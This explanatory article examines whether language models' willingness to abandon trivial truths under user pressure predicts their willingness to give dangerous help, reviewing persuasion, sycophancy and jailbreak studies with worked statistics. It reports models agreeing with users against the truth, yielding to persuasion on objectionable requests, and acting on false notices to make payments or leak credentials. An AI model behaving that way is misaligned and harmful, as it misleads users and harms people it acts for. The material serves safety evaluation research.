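# Does susceptibility to harmless manipulation predict susceptibility to dangerous manipulation?

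## The question, and why evaluators use harmless targets

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will sometimes change its answer when a user disagrees, flatters it or argues at length. Susceptibility to manipulation is how easily a model, or a person, gives in to such attempts. Researchers measure it because people may manipulate models into giving dangerous help, and models may manipulate people into making harmful choices. In many of their tests, though, the manipulator tries to get something trivial.

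In one conversation, a user insists that 2 + 2 = 5 until the model agrees. In another, a user presses the same model for help with a weapon. The target is the belief, statement or action that the manipulator tries to obtain. Agreement with the false sum is a harmless target, since nobody suffers if the attempt succeeds, and help with the weapon is a dangerous one. An evaluator who runs only the first conversation to learn about the second is using the sum as a proxy. If one model gives in on the sum after three messages and another holds out for twenty, the question is whether we should expect the first to help with the weapon sooner as well.

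### How a susceptibility test runs

The evaluator first asks the question without any pressure and records the answer as a baseline. Without it, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a wrong answer under pressure came from the pressure or from ignorance. For a dangerous request, the baseline is usually a refusal, meaning the model declines openly or does something else instead. The evaluator then applies pressure, in one message or over several turns. The messages may come from a person, a fixed script, or a second language model, called the attacking model, that writes them during the conversation. The evaluator then asks again and compares the new answer with the baseline.

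Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 sums right at baseline and abandons 20 of those 80 answers under pressure. Its flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that it abandons, is 20/80, or 25%. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) calculate the rate this way in *The Earth is Flat because*, using Farm, a set of factual questions they built with matching misinformation. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) extend that work in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* but divide by all the questions, which would give 20% in this example. The second formula can make a model that knows little look resistant to pressure, because the model has few correct answers to abandon.

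The common measure for requests that a model should refuse is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test items, on which the manipulator gets the target response. If an attacker tries each of 50 requests ten times and 30 of the 500 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 6%. If those 30 successes fall on 15 different requests, the rate per item is 30%. A reader who sees only one of these figures can easily misjudge the model. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, pressed a model to give false answers about 50 facts and counted an attack as successful on a fact if any of up to eight attempts worked. By that measure, the simplest attack succeeded on 48 of the 50 facts.

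A yes-or-no score also can't show partial changes in agreement. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) therefore ask the model to rate its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 before, during and after the conversation. They divide the change in rating by the largest change possible in that direction. A move from 2 to 4 scores 0.67 because it is two of the three possible steps up. A move from 2 to 1 scores −1 because it is the only possible step down.

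### Changing a belief and doing what one is asked

Asking a model to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 and asking it for help with a weapon differ in what they test as well as in their stakes. The false sum tests whether the model will adopt a false belief. (Most researchers in this area use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives when asked, and set aside whether models really have beliefs.) A request for dangerous help need not contain any falsehood, and the model may already have the information, so the test is mostly whether it complies. Sometimes only compliance is at issue, but a model that has accepted a false account of who is asking may comply because of that belief.

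Tests with harmless targets can mix two outcomes, a model accepting a falsehood and a model merely going along with it. Xu and colleagues noticed that a model would often agree with the user in its reply while still holding the correct answer. They therefore asked the original question again after every turn and left that exchange out of the conversation history so that it could not affect later turns. In roughly a quarter to nearly half of the conversations with ChatGPT, depending on the question set, the model sided with the user at least once while still answering this hidden check correctly. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of what is true or right. Cai had a language model sort the successful attacks. In 79% to 85% of them, the target model stated the falsehood as fact, and in the rest it merely followed the instruction, for instance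 by marking its answer as hypothetical. The split is rough because DeepSeek-Chat was the attacker, target and judge.

A model's stated beliefs and behaviour can also shift by different amounts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), persuasion shifted up to 72.7% of the stated beliefs of OpenAI's GPT-5, but only about 41% of its behaviour.

Xu and colleagues excluded outward agreement because they wanted to know whether misinformation had changed the model's beliefs, and for that purpose they were right. But a model that voices agreement without changing its answer is arguably more like a model that gives forbidden help than is a model whose answer has really changed. The hidden check may therefore remove the part of the score that bears on dangerous compliance, which would make the false sum a worse proxy for it.

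### Why evaluators choose harmless targets

When experiments try to persuade people, the first reason to use harmless targets is ethical. Researchers shouldn't try to talk volunteers out of a treatment they need just to count how many agree. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) cites an undisclosed persuasion experiment on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView that raised severe ethical concerns even though it left out topics such as incitement to crime.

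Testing manipulation on a model need not harm anyone during the test, but the records can be hazardous. A successful attempt at a dangerous target produces dangerous text and a method for getting more of it, and publishing the full data releases both. Xu and colleagues argued when they released Farm that its misinformation mostly concerns trivial questions, on which people can easily spot the error.

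Automated tests face another obstacle, because the attacking model may refuse. All ten models that Kowal and colleagues compared were willing to argue for harmless claims, but several almost always refused to argue for violence or human trafficking. When the attacking model refuses, the target faces no pressure, so the attack success rate is low even if the target is easy to manipulate.

Harmless targets are also less expensive to test and easier to score. Bozdag and colleagues automated their test because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and automation is easiest where a program can check the answer. *Truth or Sophistry?*, a 2026 test of resistance to fallacious arguments, reuses Farm's questions because each has a unique, verifiable answer. Dangerous help is harder to score because it comes in degrees. A model may describe an approach in general terms but withhold the crucial detail,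 and it can take an expert to tell that answer from a complete one.

These are good reasons to use a proxy, but they are not evidence that it works. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) study how far AI adds to people's capacity to do harm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, they recommend safe stand-in tasks on ethical and security grounds, but warn that performance on these tasks does not always predict what happens in real situations.

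Harmless targets include sums, trivia and matters of opinion, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. OpenAI has tests in which one model tries to get another to say a keyword or donate money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 study with human participants, measures changes in belief separately from actions such as signing a petition or donating. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1% when the target was an insult to the user, and from 35.3% to 51.3% in a later study of requests about regulated drugs. The later study also used newer models, so the smaller rise can't be attributed to the target alone. Unlike the false sum, the keyword and the insult resemble dangerous help in that the manipulator succeeds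 when the model does what it is asked to do.

### From false sums to long conversations

An early version of the false-sum test comes from research on sycophancy at Google DeepMind. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested four versions of Flan-PaLM, a Google model trained to follow instructions, on 2,500 plainly wrong addition statements, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, every version except the smallest rejected nearly all the statements. When the user claimed to agree with a statement, all four tended to reverse themselves and agree too, even though three of them had shown they could recognize the errors.

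The test contained no correct sums, so a model that disagreed with everything would have earned a perfect score. In preliminary experiments, Wei and colleagues found no significant sycophancy in two other systems of the time, ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

Farm used arguments instead of bare statements of opinion. Xu and colleagues took 1,500 questions that GPT-4 could answer, had GPT-4 write persuasive misinformation about them, and tested five models over up to four turns. After the first turn, which simply asserted the falsehood, the models had abandoned between 4.1% and 63.4% of their correct answers. By the fourth, the range was 20.7% for GPT-4 to 78.2% for Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. GPT-4 rarely changed its answers in response to repetition but did so more often in response to argument. A harmless test can therefore overstate a model's resistance simply because the pressure is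 too crude, apart from any effect of the target.

Later tests covered more subjects and used longer conversations. Huang and colleagues added medical questions and judgments about hateful language, and found that their six models were on average less resistant on medicine than on general knowledge. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) returned to very simple propositions, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round, and kept up the pressure for 20 turns. It compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026. Some of the newer models withstood pressure that had worked on the older ones, but every model gave way in some cases.

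That last result depends on a strict standard. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and marked a turn as a failure if the model gave way in any run. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way, even if the model didn't endorse the falsehood. Even so, the trend matters when choosing a proxy. One mistaken user was enough to sway Flan-PaLM in 2023, but a test that relies on one would probably reveal little about the differences between current models.

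### Three possible answers

Both results may come from a single general tendency to give too much weight to what the user wants or asserts, whatever the subject. If so, models that readily accept false sums should also readily give dangerous help, and training that corrects one fault should reduce the other. Bozdag and colleagues lean toward this view when they treat jailbreaks, attempts to get a model past its safety rules, as a case of susceptibility to persuasion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) similarly attributes both problems to irrelevant cues in the prompt, and describes training models to respond consistently despite them.

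Alternatively, the weaknesses may be separate. Holding on to a fact depends on what a model has learned and how it handles counterarguments, while refusing a dangerous request depends largely on safety training for such requests. A developer could improve one without changing the other. Sokol and colleagues similarly distinguish their own work on factual commitments from research on jailbreaks, which typically targets safety guardrails. If the weaknesses are separate in this way, a low flip rate on sums is not evidence that a model would resist manipulation about weapons.

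Alternatively, pressure may affect a model in much the same way in both conversations, but a dangerous request must also get past the model's safety training, whereas a false sum does not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous attempt succeeds only if the pressure works and the safety training fails, and that the two are independent. Model A yields to pressure 60% of the time and its safety training fails 5% of the time, so the dangerous attempt succeeds 3% of the time. Model B yields only 30% of the time, but its safety training fails half the time, so the attempt succeeds 15% of the time. The false-sum test would rank A as more susceptible, although B is five times as likely to give the dangerous help. If someone retrained A to undo its safety training, however, its rate would rise to 60%, and the harmless test would have been a better warning than the earlier 3% result.

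## What a harmless test must show to stand in for a dangerous one

Suppose a model abandons 20% of its correct sums under pressure. An evaluator might use that figure to estimate how often the model would give dangerous help, perhaps to decide whether it is safe to release. The evaluator might instead use it to choose between models, assuming that the one that abandons fewer sums is also harder to talk into dangerous help. If retraining lowers the figure to 10%, the developer might conclude that the model now resists dangerous manipulation better too. The first use assumes that the harmless test predicts the rate of dangerous help, the second that it ranks models correctly, and the third that improvement on it carries over to dangerous manipulation. Any of these assumptions can be true while the others are false.

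### Level, order and change

To predict how often a model will give in to dangerous manipulation, an evaluator needs a way to convert harmless rates into dangerous ones. That requires measuring both rates on some models and having a reason to think the same conversion applies to the next model. If three models give in on 20%, 40% and 60% of arithmetic problems, and on 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of dangerous requests, they rank in the same order on both tests. But an evaluator couldn't tell from the arithmetic results alone that the dangerous rates are 200 times lower.

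For a release decision, it might be enough to know that dangerous manipulation succeeds no more often than harmless manipulation. This is true if the dangerous response is harder to obtain. Safety training makes that likely for requests about weapons, but it may not be true for medical falsehoods, which the models Huang, Kwak and An tested resisted less well than falsehoods about general knowledge.

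A claim about order needs only rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). The evaluator ranks the models on each test, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and there are no ties. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. If five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on sums but 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on dangerous requests, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

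A claim about change needs experiments in which researchers measure a model on both targets, train it differently, measure it again, and then repeat this with other models and other kinds of training. Comparing finished models can't replace them, however many models there are, because the models differ in many ways besides the training in question.

### What the correlation compares

The correlation between harmless and dangerous results also depends on what the evaluator compares. In these invented figures, an evaluator tries a weak, a medium and a strong attack on four models.

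| Model | Success on harmless target (weak, medium, strong) | Success on dangerous target (weak, medium, strong) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20%, 30% | 3%, 4%, 5% |
| B | 30%, 40%, 50% | 7%, 8%, 9% |
| C | 50%, 60%, 70% | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| D | 70%, 80%, 90% | 5%, 6%, 7% |

Averaged over the models, the three attacks succeed 40%, 50% and 60% of the time on the harmless target and 4%, 5% and 6% of the time on the dangerous one. The attacks rank in the same order on both targets, so ρ is 1. Averaged over the attacks, the success rates against the four models are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on the harmless target but 4%, 8%, 2% and 6% on the dangerous one, so ρ is 0. The harmless target would therefore identify the strongest attack but would not help find the most resistant model.

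The same thing happens with real scores. The Brier score measures the gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Researchers often use it to compare methods of improving one model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and it may work well for that. But *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that across different language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, so ranking models by Brier score was almost the same as ranking them by how often they were right.

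Comparing items is harder, because no dangerous request naturally corresponds to a false sum. An evaluator can create pairs by keeping the wording and changing only what the manipulator wants. In studies of people, averages can hide whether the same people accept both kinds of claim. If persuasion gets 30 of 100 volunteers to accept a harmless claim and 30 to accept a harmful one, they may be the same 30 people, or the two groups may have nobody in common. To distinguish these cases, a study must record both results for each person.

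### A toy model of giving way

Let s be a model's general pliability, and let b be the barrier that a manipulator must overcome to obtain a particular target. Suppose that the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − b)).

The chance is the logistic function of s − b, where s is the model's pliability and b is the barrier. It is 50% when the two are equal, and it moves toward 100% as pliability rises above the barrier and toward 0% as it falls below. In an example with three models, one is pliable (s = 1), one middling (s = 0) and one stubborn (s = −1), and the barrier for a false sum is 0.

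| Target | Pliable | Middling | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sum, b = 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Dangerous request, b = 5 for every model | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Dangerous request, b = 7, 5 and 2 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.7% |

When all three models have the same dangerous barrier, the false sum predicts their order perfectly. But an evaluator who tried to confirm this with 100 dangerous attempts per model would probably fail. On average, the pliable model would give in about twice and each of the others less than once. The chance of no successes is 16% for the pliable model, 51% for the middling one and 78% for the stubborn one. The attempts would rank the three correctly, without ties, only about 18% of the time.

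This is a floor effect, a loss of information when nearly every score is close to zero. A weak correlation between a harmless test and a dangerous one may therefore mean only that the dangerous test recorded too few successes. On the dangerous test, an evaluator would need a few thousand attempts on each model to separate the middling one from the stubborn one. With 100 false sums, the evaluator would almost always rank them correctly. This is a good argument for proxies, but only if the barriers really are equal. In that case, the harmless test is a better guide to how the models rank in susceptibility to dangerous manipulation than a dangerous test of the same size.

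Developers train their models differently, so there is little reason to expect equal barriers. If the barriers are 7, 5 and 2, the order on dangerous requests reverses, but the results on sums stay the same.

Even then, a change in a model's rate on sums may be a good guide to the change in its dangerous rate. Suppose new training lowers pliability by 1 in all three models. Their rates on sums fall to 50%, 27% and 12%, and their dangerous rates fall from 0.2%, 0.7% and 4.7% to about 0.1%, 0.2% and 1.8%. Every model improves on both, although the correlation across models is −1. So a correlation across models, whether good or poor, doesn't settle whether a change in one rate predicts a change in the other.

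The change depends on which part of the model the training affects. The next table starts from the pliable model with a dangerous barrier of 5.

| Change in training | False sum | Dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1.8% |
| Pliability falls by 1 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Barrier for sums rises by 2 | 27% | 1.8% |
| Barrier for dangerous requests rises by 2 | 73% | 0.2% |
| Pliability falls by 1, barrier for dangerous requests falls by 3 | 50% | 12% |

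Raising the barrier for sums gives the best score on the harmless test but has no effect on the response to dangerous requests. A developer could easily get this result by training a model on false sums and then using false sums to check its safety. In the last row, the harmless score improves while the dangerous rate rises more than sixfold.

Psychometricians use the same formula for exams, with s as a student's ability and b as a question's difficulty. This one-parameter logistic model assumes that each question is equally hard for everyone, just as the second row of the first table assumes the same barrier for every model. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used it in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* to check whether two benchmarks reflect one trait or two. They hid a fifth of the models' answers and predicted them from the rest, first with one trait per model for both benchmarks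 and then with a separate trait for each benchmark. If separate traits predict the hidden answers clearly better, a single trait like s is not enough for both benchmarks.

Separate traits helped most when Desai and colleagues paired tests of refusal with tests of over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests. But models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so each score helps predict the other. A single trait that has to push both scores in the same direction can't represent that inverse relationship. An evaluator who applied this check to sums and dangerous requests would need to look at the direction of the relationship before rejecting sums as a proxy.

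### Unreliable scores

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models and not from luck. If V is the variance between models, W is the variance from one attempt to the next within a model, and n is the number of attempts per model, then

reliability = V / (V + W/n).

In the toy model with equal barriers and 100 attempts, reliability is about 0.96 for sums and 0.42 for dangerous requests. With real data, researchers often estimate reliability by splitting a test's items into random halves and checking how closely the two halves agree.

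Unreliable scores make a correlation look weaker than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁ × r₂).

Here the square root of 0.96 × 0.42 is about 0.63, so two tests of exactly the same trait would show a correlation of only about 0.63 on average. An observed correlation of 0.30 would become 0.47 after correction.

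The correction can also show that a low correlation is not due to noise. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared tests of how persuasive models are. The correction raised the average correlation among the reliable tests only from 0.25 to 0.29.

The correction for attenuation estimates how strongly two tests would correlate without noise, but it can't identify which model is the dangerous one. If a dangerous test has almost no reliability, the formula divides by a number close to zero and may produce a correlation above 1. The correction also misses errors that repeat. If a grader consistently mistakes one model's vague answers for dangerous help, it will repeat the mistake in both halves of the test, and the scores will look reliable.

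### Capability as a common cause

Two tests can agree because both depend on a third factor. General capability is an obvious candidate, since tests of quite different skills tend to rank models similarly. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the average rank correlation between capability benchmarks is 0.79, and every pair is positively correlated.

Ren and colleagues measured how strongly scores on each safety test correlated with capability across chat models available in 2024. They combined 12 benchmarks into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. More capable models tended to do worse at resisting both sycophancy (a correlation of −0.67) and jailbreaks (−0.28 to −0.43, depending on the attack).

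If capability were the only link between the two kinds of resistance, we would still expect a correlation of roughly 0.19 to 0.29 between them, the product of their correlations with capability. An evaluator could easily mistake this for evidence of a shared weakness to manipulation. More capable models are also not always less resistant, since GPT-4 resisted Farm's misinformation much better than Llama-2-7B.

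A partial correlation estimates what remains after removing capability. If a and b are the two tests and c is the capability score, it is

(r_ab − r_ac × r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²)).

Suppose the harmless and dangerous tests correlate at 0.5 with each other, and each correlates at 0.6 with capability. Controlling for capability, the partial correlation between the tests is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22. The drop can be larger. For one pair of persuasion tests, Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the correlation fell from 0.56 to −0.01.

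A harmless test that predicts susceptibility to dangerous manipulation only because it measures general capability can still help an evaluator rank a wide range of models, but an ordinary capability benchmark might work just as well. The test is much less useful for comparing models of similar capability. It also gives no reason to think that training a model to stick to its arithmetic answers would make it refuse dangerous requests.

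How a test is scored can have a similar effect. In Desai and colleagues' data, a shared answer and scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. For example, results on a multiple-choice refusal test were closer to results on other multiple-choice tests than to results on refusal tests graded by a language model. A harmless test and a dangerous test may therefore agree partly because they use the same grader.

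### Correlations from few models

Even a correlation free of these problems is uncertain when it comes from a handful of models. If two tests are unrelated, the standard error of their rank correlation for n models is about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.45 for six models, 0.27 for fifteen and 0.10 for a hundred. The earlier example with five models had a ρ of 0.8. Of the 120 possible ways to order five models, 8 give a correlation at least that high, so two unrelated tests would reach it about 7% of the time.

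Low correlations are just as uncertain. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in each of six settings and found an average correlation of 0.055 between settings. The average is more informative than the correlation between any two settings, but it is still based on only six models.

The choice of models also affects how well two tests agree. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found that agreement between two popular benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 on Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, depending on which models were compared. They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range. They also found that agreement is usually lower among models of similar rank, because small differences are enough to change their order. A harmless test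 might therefore separate weak models from strong ones very well but not help in choosing between the best two.

Models from the same family often share training data and methods, so each adds less information than an unrelated model would. Desai and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single models. If ten of fifteen models are versions of the same system, the standard error of 0.27 is too small.

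### What surrogate endpoints show about change

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint in place of the outcome they care about. For example, they can measure cholesterol sooner or more cheaply than they can count heart attacks or deaths. Their experience with surrogates is directly relevant to whether a harmless test can be used to judge new safety training.

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for death, and doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives by randomly assigning patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress to receive either a drug or a placebo. According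 to Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The extra beats were associated with a higher risk of death and the drugs reduced them, but patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for a surrogate. The main one, according to the review *Informed decision‐making*, is that the surrogate must capture all of the treatment's effect on the real outcome. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing their treatment should not improve our estimate of their risk. For language models, this would mean that two groups with the same flip rate on sums give dangerous help equally often, even if only one group has had the new safety training.

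The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. They are hard to meet partly because researchers have to show that the treatment makes no further difference, and a small trial can miss a real difference.

A high correlation between the two tests is much easier to show, but even a perfect one isn't enough. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) demonstrates this with a graph of two treatment groups, and invented figures for three models can show the same thing. Suppose that before new training, the models give in to manipulation on 20%, 40% and 60% of sums and on 1%, 2% and 3% of dangerous requests. After it, they give in on 10%, 20% and 30% of sums and on 2%, 4% and 6% of dangerous requests. The correlation is perfect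 both times, yet the training has halved the rate on sums and doubled the rate on dangerous requests, because it changed the relationship between the two.

This can happen when the surrogate lumps together cases of different kinds. Baker and Kramer give the example of finasteride, a drug tested for preventing prostate cancer. Men who took it had fewer prostate cancers than men on placebo, but a larger share of those cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to kill. Failures on false sums are also of different kinds. Suppose a model gives way on 40 of 100 sums, really changing its answer in 30 and merely going along with the user in 10. After training, it gives way on 20 but is merely going along in 15. If going along with the user is what leads to dangerous help, the model has become more dangerous even though it gives way half as often.

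A treatment can also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Hormone therapy with estrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but in a randomized trial it increased the number of cardiac events. Baker and Kramer conclude that it is risky to use a surrogate established for one class of drugs to judge another.

Researchers can test a surrogate more directly by collecting many trials and checking whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. Medicine seldom has enough comparable trials for this, but AI developers can train many versions of a small model and measure susceptibility to both harmless and dangerous manipulation in each. The result would still apply mainly to the kinds of training they tried. If training against sycophancy lowers both the flip rate on sums and the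 rate of dangerous help, that is some evidence that the two rates move together under other training against sycophancy, but much weaker evidence that they do so when a model is trained to refuse particular requests.

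## Comparisons across models

Several studies have tested the same models under both factual and safety-related pressure, so their results can show whether models rank similarly on both. None pairs silly claims with the gravest dangers. Some of the factual targets are professional exam questions, which are much harder than 2 + 2 = 5, and the safety-related targets include multiple-choice safety questions and social stereotypes, which are far less serious than help with a weapon. If susceptibility carries over between these targets, it still may not carry over from false sums to weapons, but if it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to do so in the more extreme case.

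### Exam questions and safety questions

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, using a method they call DuET-PD. Their factual questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark in fields such as law, health and engineering. Their safety questions, each with one safe answer, come from SALAD-Bench, which covers topics such as misinformation and toxicity. They selected 1,300 factual questions and 946 safety questions and kept half of each set for testing.

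Each model first answered without pressure. When its answer was right, the researchers sent three messages, one at a time, each insisting that a particular wrong option was correct. One version of the attack only repeated the assertion, and six others added an argument or an emotional appeal. After every message, the researchers used the same kind of hidden check as Xu and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the messages in advance. When it refused to argue for an unsafe answer, other models or the researchers supplied the text, so its refusals don't make the safety results look better.

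By the third message, the models had abandoned an average of 79.31% of their correct exam answers and 52.15% of their safe answers.

| Model | Flip rate, exam questions | Flip rate, safety questions | Rank, exam | Rank, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.08% | 12.47% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.75% | 44.08% | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.28% | 24.35% | 3 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 73.34% | 45.57% | 4 | 5 |
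| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 83.07% | 66.50% | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.77% | 26.58% | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.70% | 75.06% | 7 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.18% | 80.58% | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.65% | 94.16% | 9 | 9 |

Tan and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two columns, but their rates are enough to calculate one. For the rank correlation, the differences between the two ranks are 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 16, so

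ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) / (9 × 80) = 0.87.

Pearson's correlation uses the rates themselves and measures how close the nine points come to a straight line. Write x for a model's flip rate on exam questions and y for its rate on safety questions, each measured from the average of its column. The products xy add up to 2,782, the squares of x to 1,747 and the squares of y to 6,413, so

r = 2,782 / √(1,747 × 6,413) = 0.83.

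This is the best evidence so far that a factual test can rank models by their resistance on safety questions, but nine models leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Pearson's correlation would run from about 0.37 to 0.96. They aren't independent, because four developers made two models each. Averaging each pair leaves five data points, one per developer, with a Pearson correlation of 0.73 and a rank correlation of 0.70. Two unrelated tests would produce a rank correlation at least that high about 12% of the time.

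General capability could also make the two rankings agree. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked eleven models to prove false theorems and found a correlation of −0.68 between sycophancy and ability, so the stronger models tended to go along with the user less. The chat models that Ren and colleagues compared showed the opposite relationship. In DuET-PD, though, capability doesn't seem to account for much of the agreement. The partial correlation between the two flip rates is still about 0.77 after controlling for each model's exam score before any pressure, a rough measure of capability.

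The shared format is harder to rule out. Both halves of DuET-PD use multiple-choice questions, the same sequence of messages and the same scoring method. In Desai and colleagues' data, benchmarks with this kind of overlap tended to agree more closely. A model that picks whatever option the last message recommended would do badly on both halves, but it might still refuse to write dangerous instructions, which is different from choosing an unsafe option.

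The lower average on safety questions may not reflect stronger resistance. No human judges compared how persuasive the messages were, and an argument for an unsafe answer may be less convincing than an argument for a plausible wrong answer in an exam. Each model also faced pressure only on questions it had first answered correctly, so the sets of questions differed. GPT-4o initially gave the safe answer to 85% of the safety questions, and Qwen2-7B to 54%.

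### The case of Gemma-2-9B

A high correlation across models can hide a very bad prediction for one of them. Suppose an evaluator had both flip rates for eight of the models and only the exam rate for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. The straight line that best fits the other eight is

safety rate = 1.746 × exam rate − 81.7.

Gemma's exam rate is 85.77%, so the line predicts a safety rate of 68%. The measured rate is 26.58%, close to GPT-4o-mini's and 41 percentage points below the prediction.

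The prediction error is largest for Gemma. For the other models it ranges from 3 to 20 points, and the average over all nine is about 14. An evaluator who ignored the exam results and guessed that each model's safety rate was the average of the other eight would typically be wrong by about 27 points. The factual test therefore cuts the typical error roughly in half, but its prediction for a single model can still be far off.

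For Gemma, the mistake would only make an evaluator too cautious. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted rate was 74% but the measured rate was 94%, so an evaluator would not be cautious enough.

Gemma, the single outlier among the nine models, also stands out in an earlier study with different questions, which makes its result less likely to be an accident. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which includes 200 questions built on a false factual assumption and 200 built on a stereotype. The user presses the assumption for five turns, and the score is the average turn at which the model first fails to correct it, so a higher score is better.

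Across the 11 chat models, the two scores have a Pearson correlation of about 0.63 and a rank correlation of about 0.52, again calculated from the published results. Gemma-2-9B accounts for much of the disagreement. It comes second from last on false assumptions but third on stereotypes, and without it the Pearson correlation rises to about 0.81. A line fitted to the other ten models predicts that Gemma would give way on stereotypes at turn 1.0 on average, but it lasted until turn 2.4.

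The most likely explanation is that Google's safety training made Gemma unusually resistant on recognizable safety topics without making it much better at defending facts. Hong and colleagues also tested the base version of Gemma, before it was trained to act as an assistant, and it scored only 1.17 on stereotypes. In the other two families with base versions, Qwen and Llama, the base models did better on stereotypes than the chat models.

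Whatever protects Gemma on those topics protects it much less when the danger is harder to recognize. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices with instructions to take actions such as making a payment, disclosing credentials or changing an appointment. A simulated user then asked the model to act on the notice with simulated tools. The researchers counted an attempt as harmful if the model issued a complete tool call with the harmful content.

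Gemma-2-9B acted on 91% of the false notices, compared with 98% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers first asked the models to rate a notice's credibility, Gemma acted on 83% and Llama on 75%. On DuET-PD's safety questions, Gemma's flip rate was 27% and Llama's was 94%. Choosing Gemma for its resistance on those questions would therefore give little or no protection against false notices. A payment is an ordinary request, so safety training gives a model little reason to refuse it unless the model recognizes that the notice is false.

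Spotting the problem does not always protect a model either. Kanaan and colleagues found that the five models still made harmful calls in 27% to 99% of the cases where they had rated the notice untrustworthy, depending on the model. A test based only on a model's stated beliefs would count those cases as successful resistance.

### False assumptions and stereotypes over 25 turns

Five turns may be too few to reveal differences between recent models. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) took 100 questions with false assumptions and 100 with stereotypes from the same sources as SYCON-Bench and extended the conversations to as many as 25 turns. An attacking model played a sincerely mistaken user and wrote each message in response to the target model's last reply. A judge counted a collapse only if the target model asserted the false assumption or the stereotype as a general truth.

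The table gives the share of questions on which each of the four commercial models had collapsed.

| Model | False assumptions, 5 turns | False assumptions, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

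The models rank in the same order in all four columns. The factual figures include 2 to 8 questions, out of 100, on which a model never stated the correct position in the first place, but removing them doesn't change the order.

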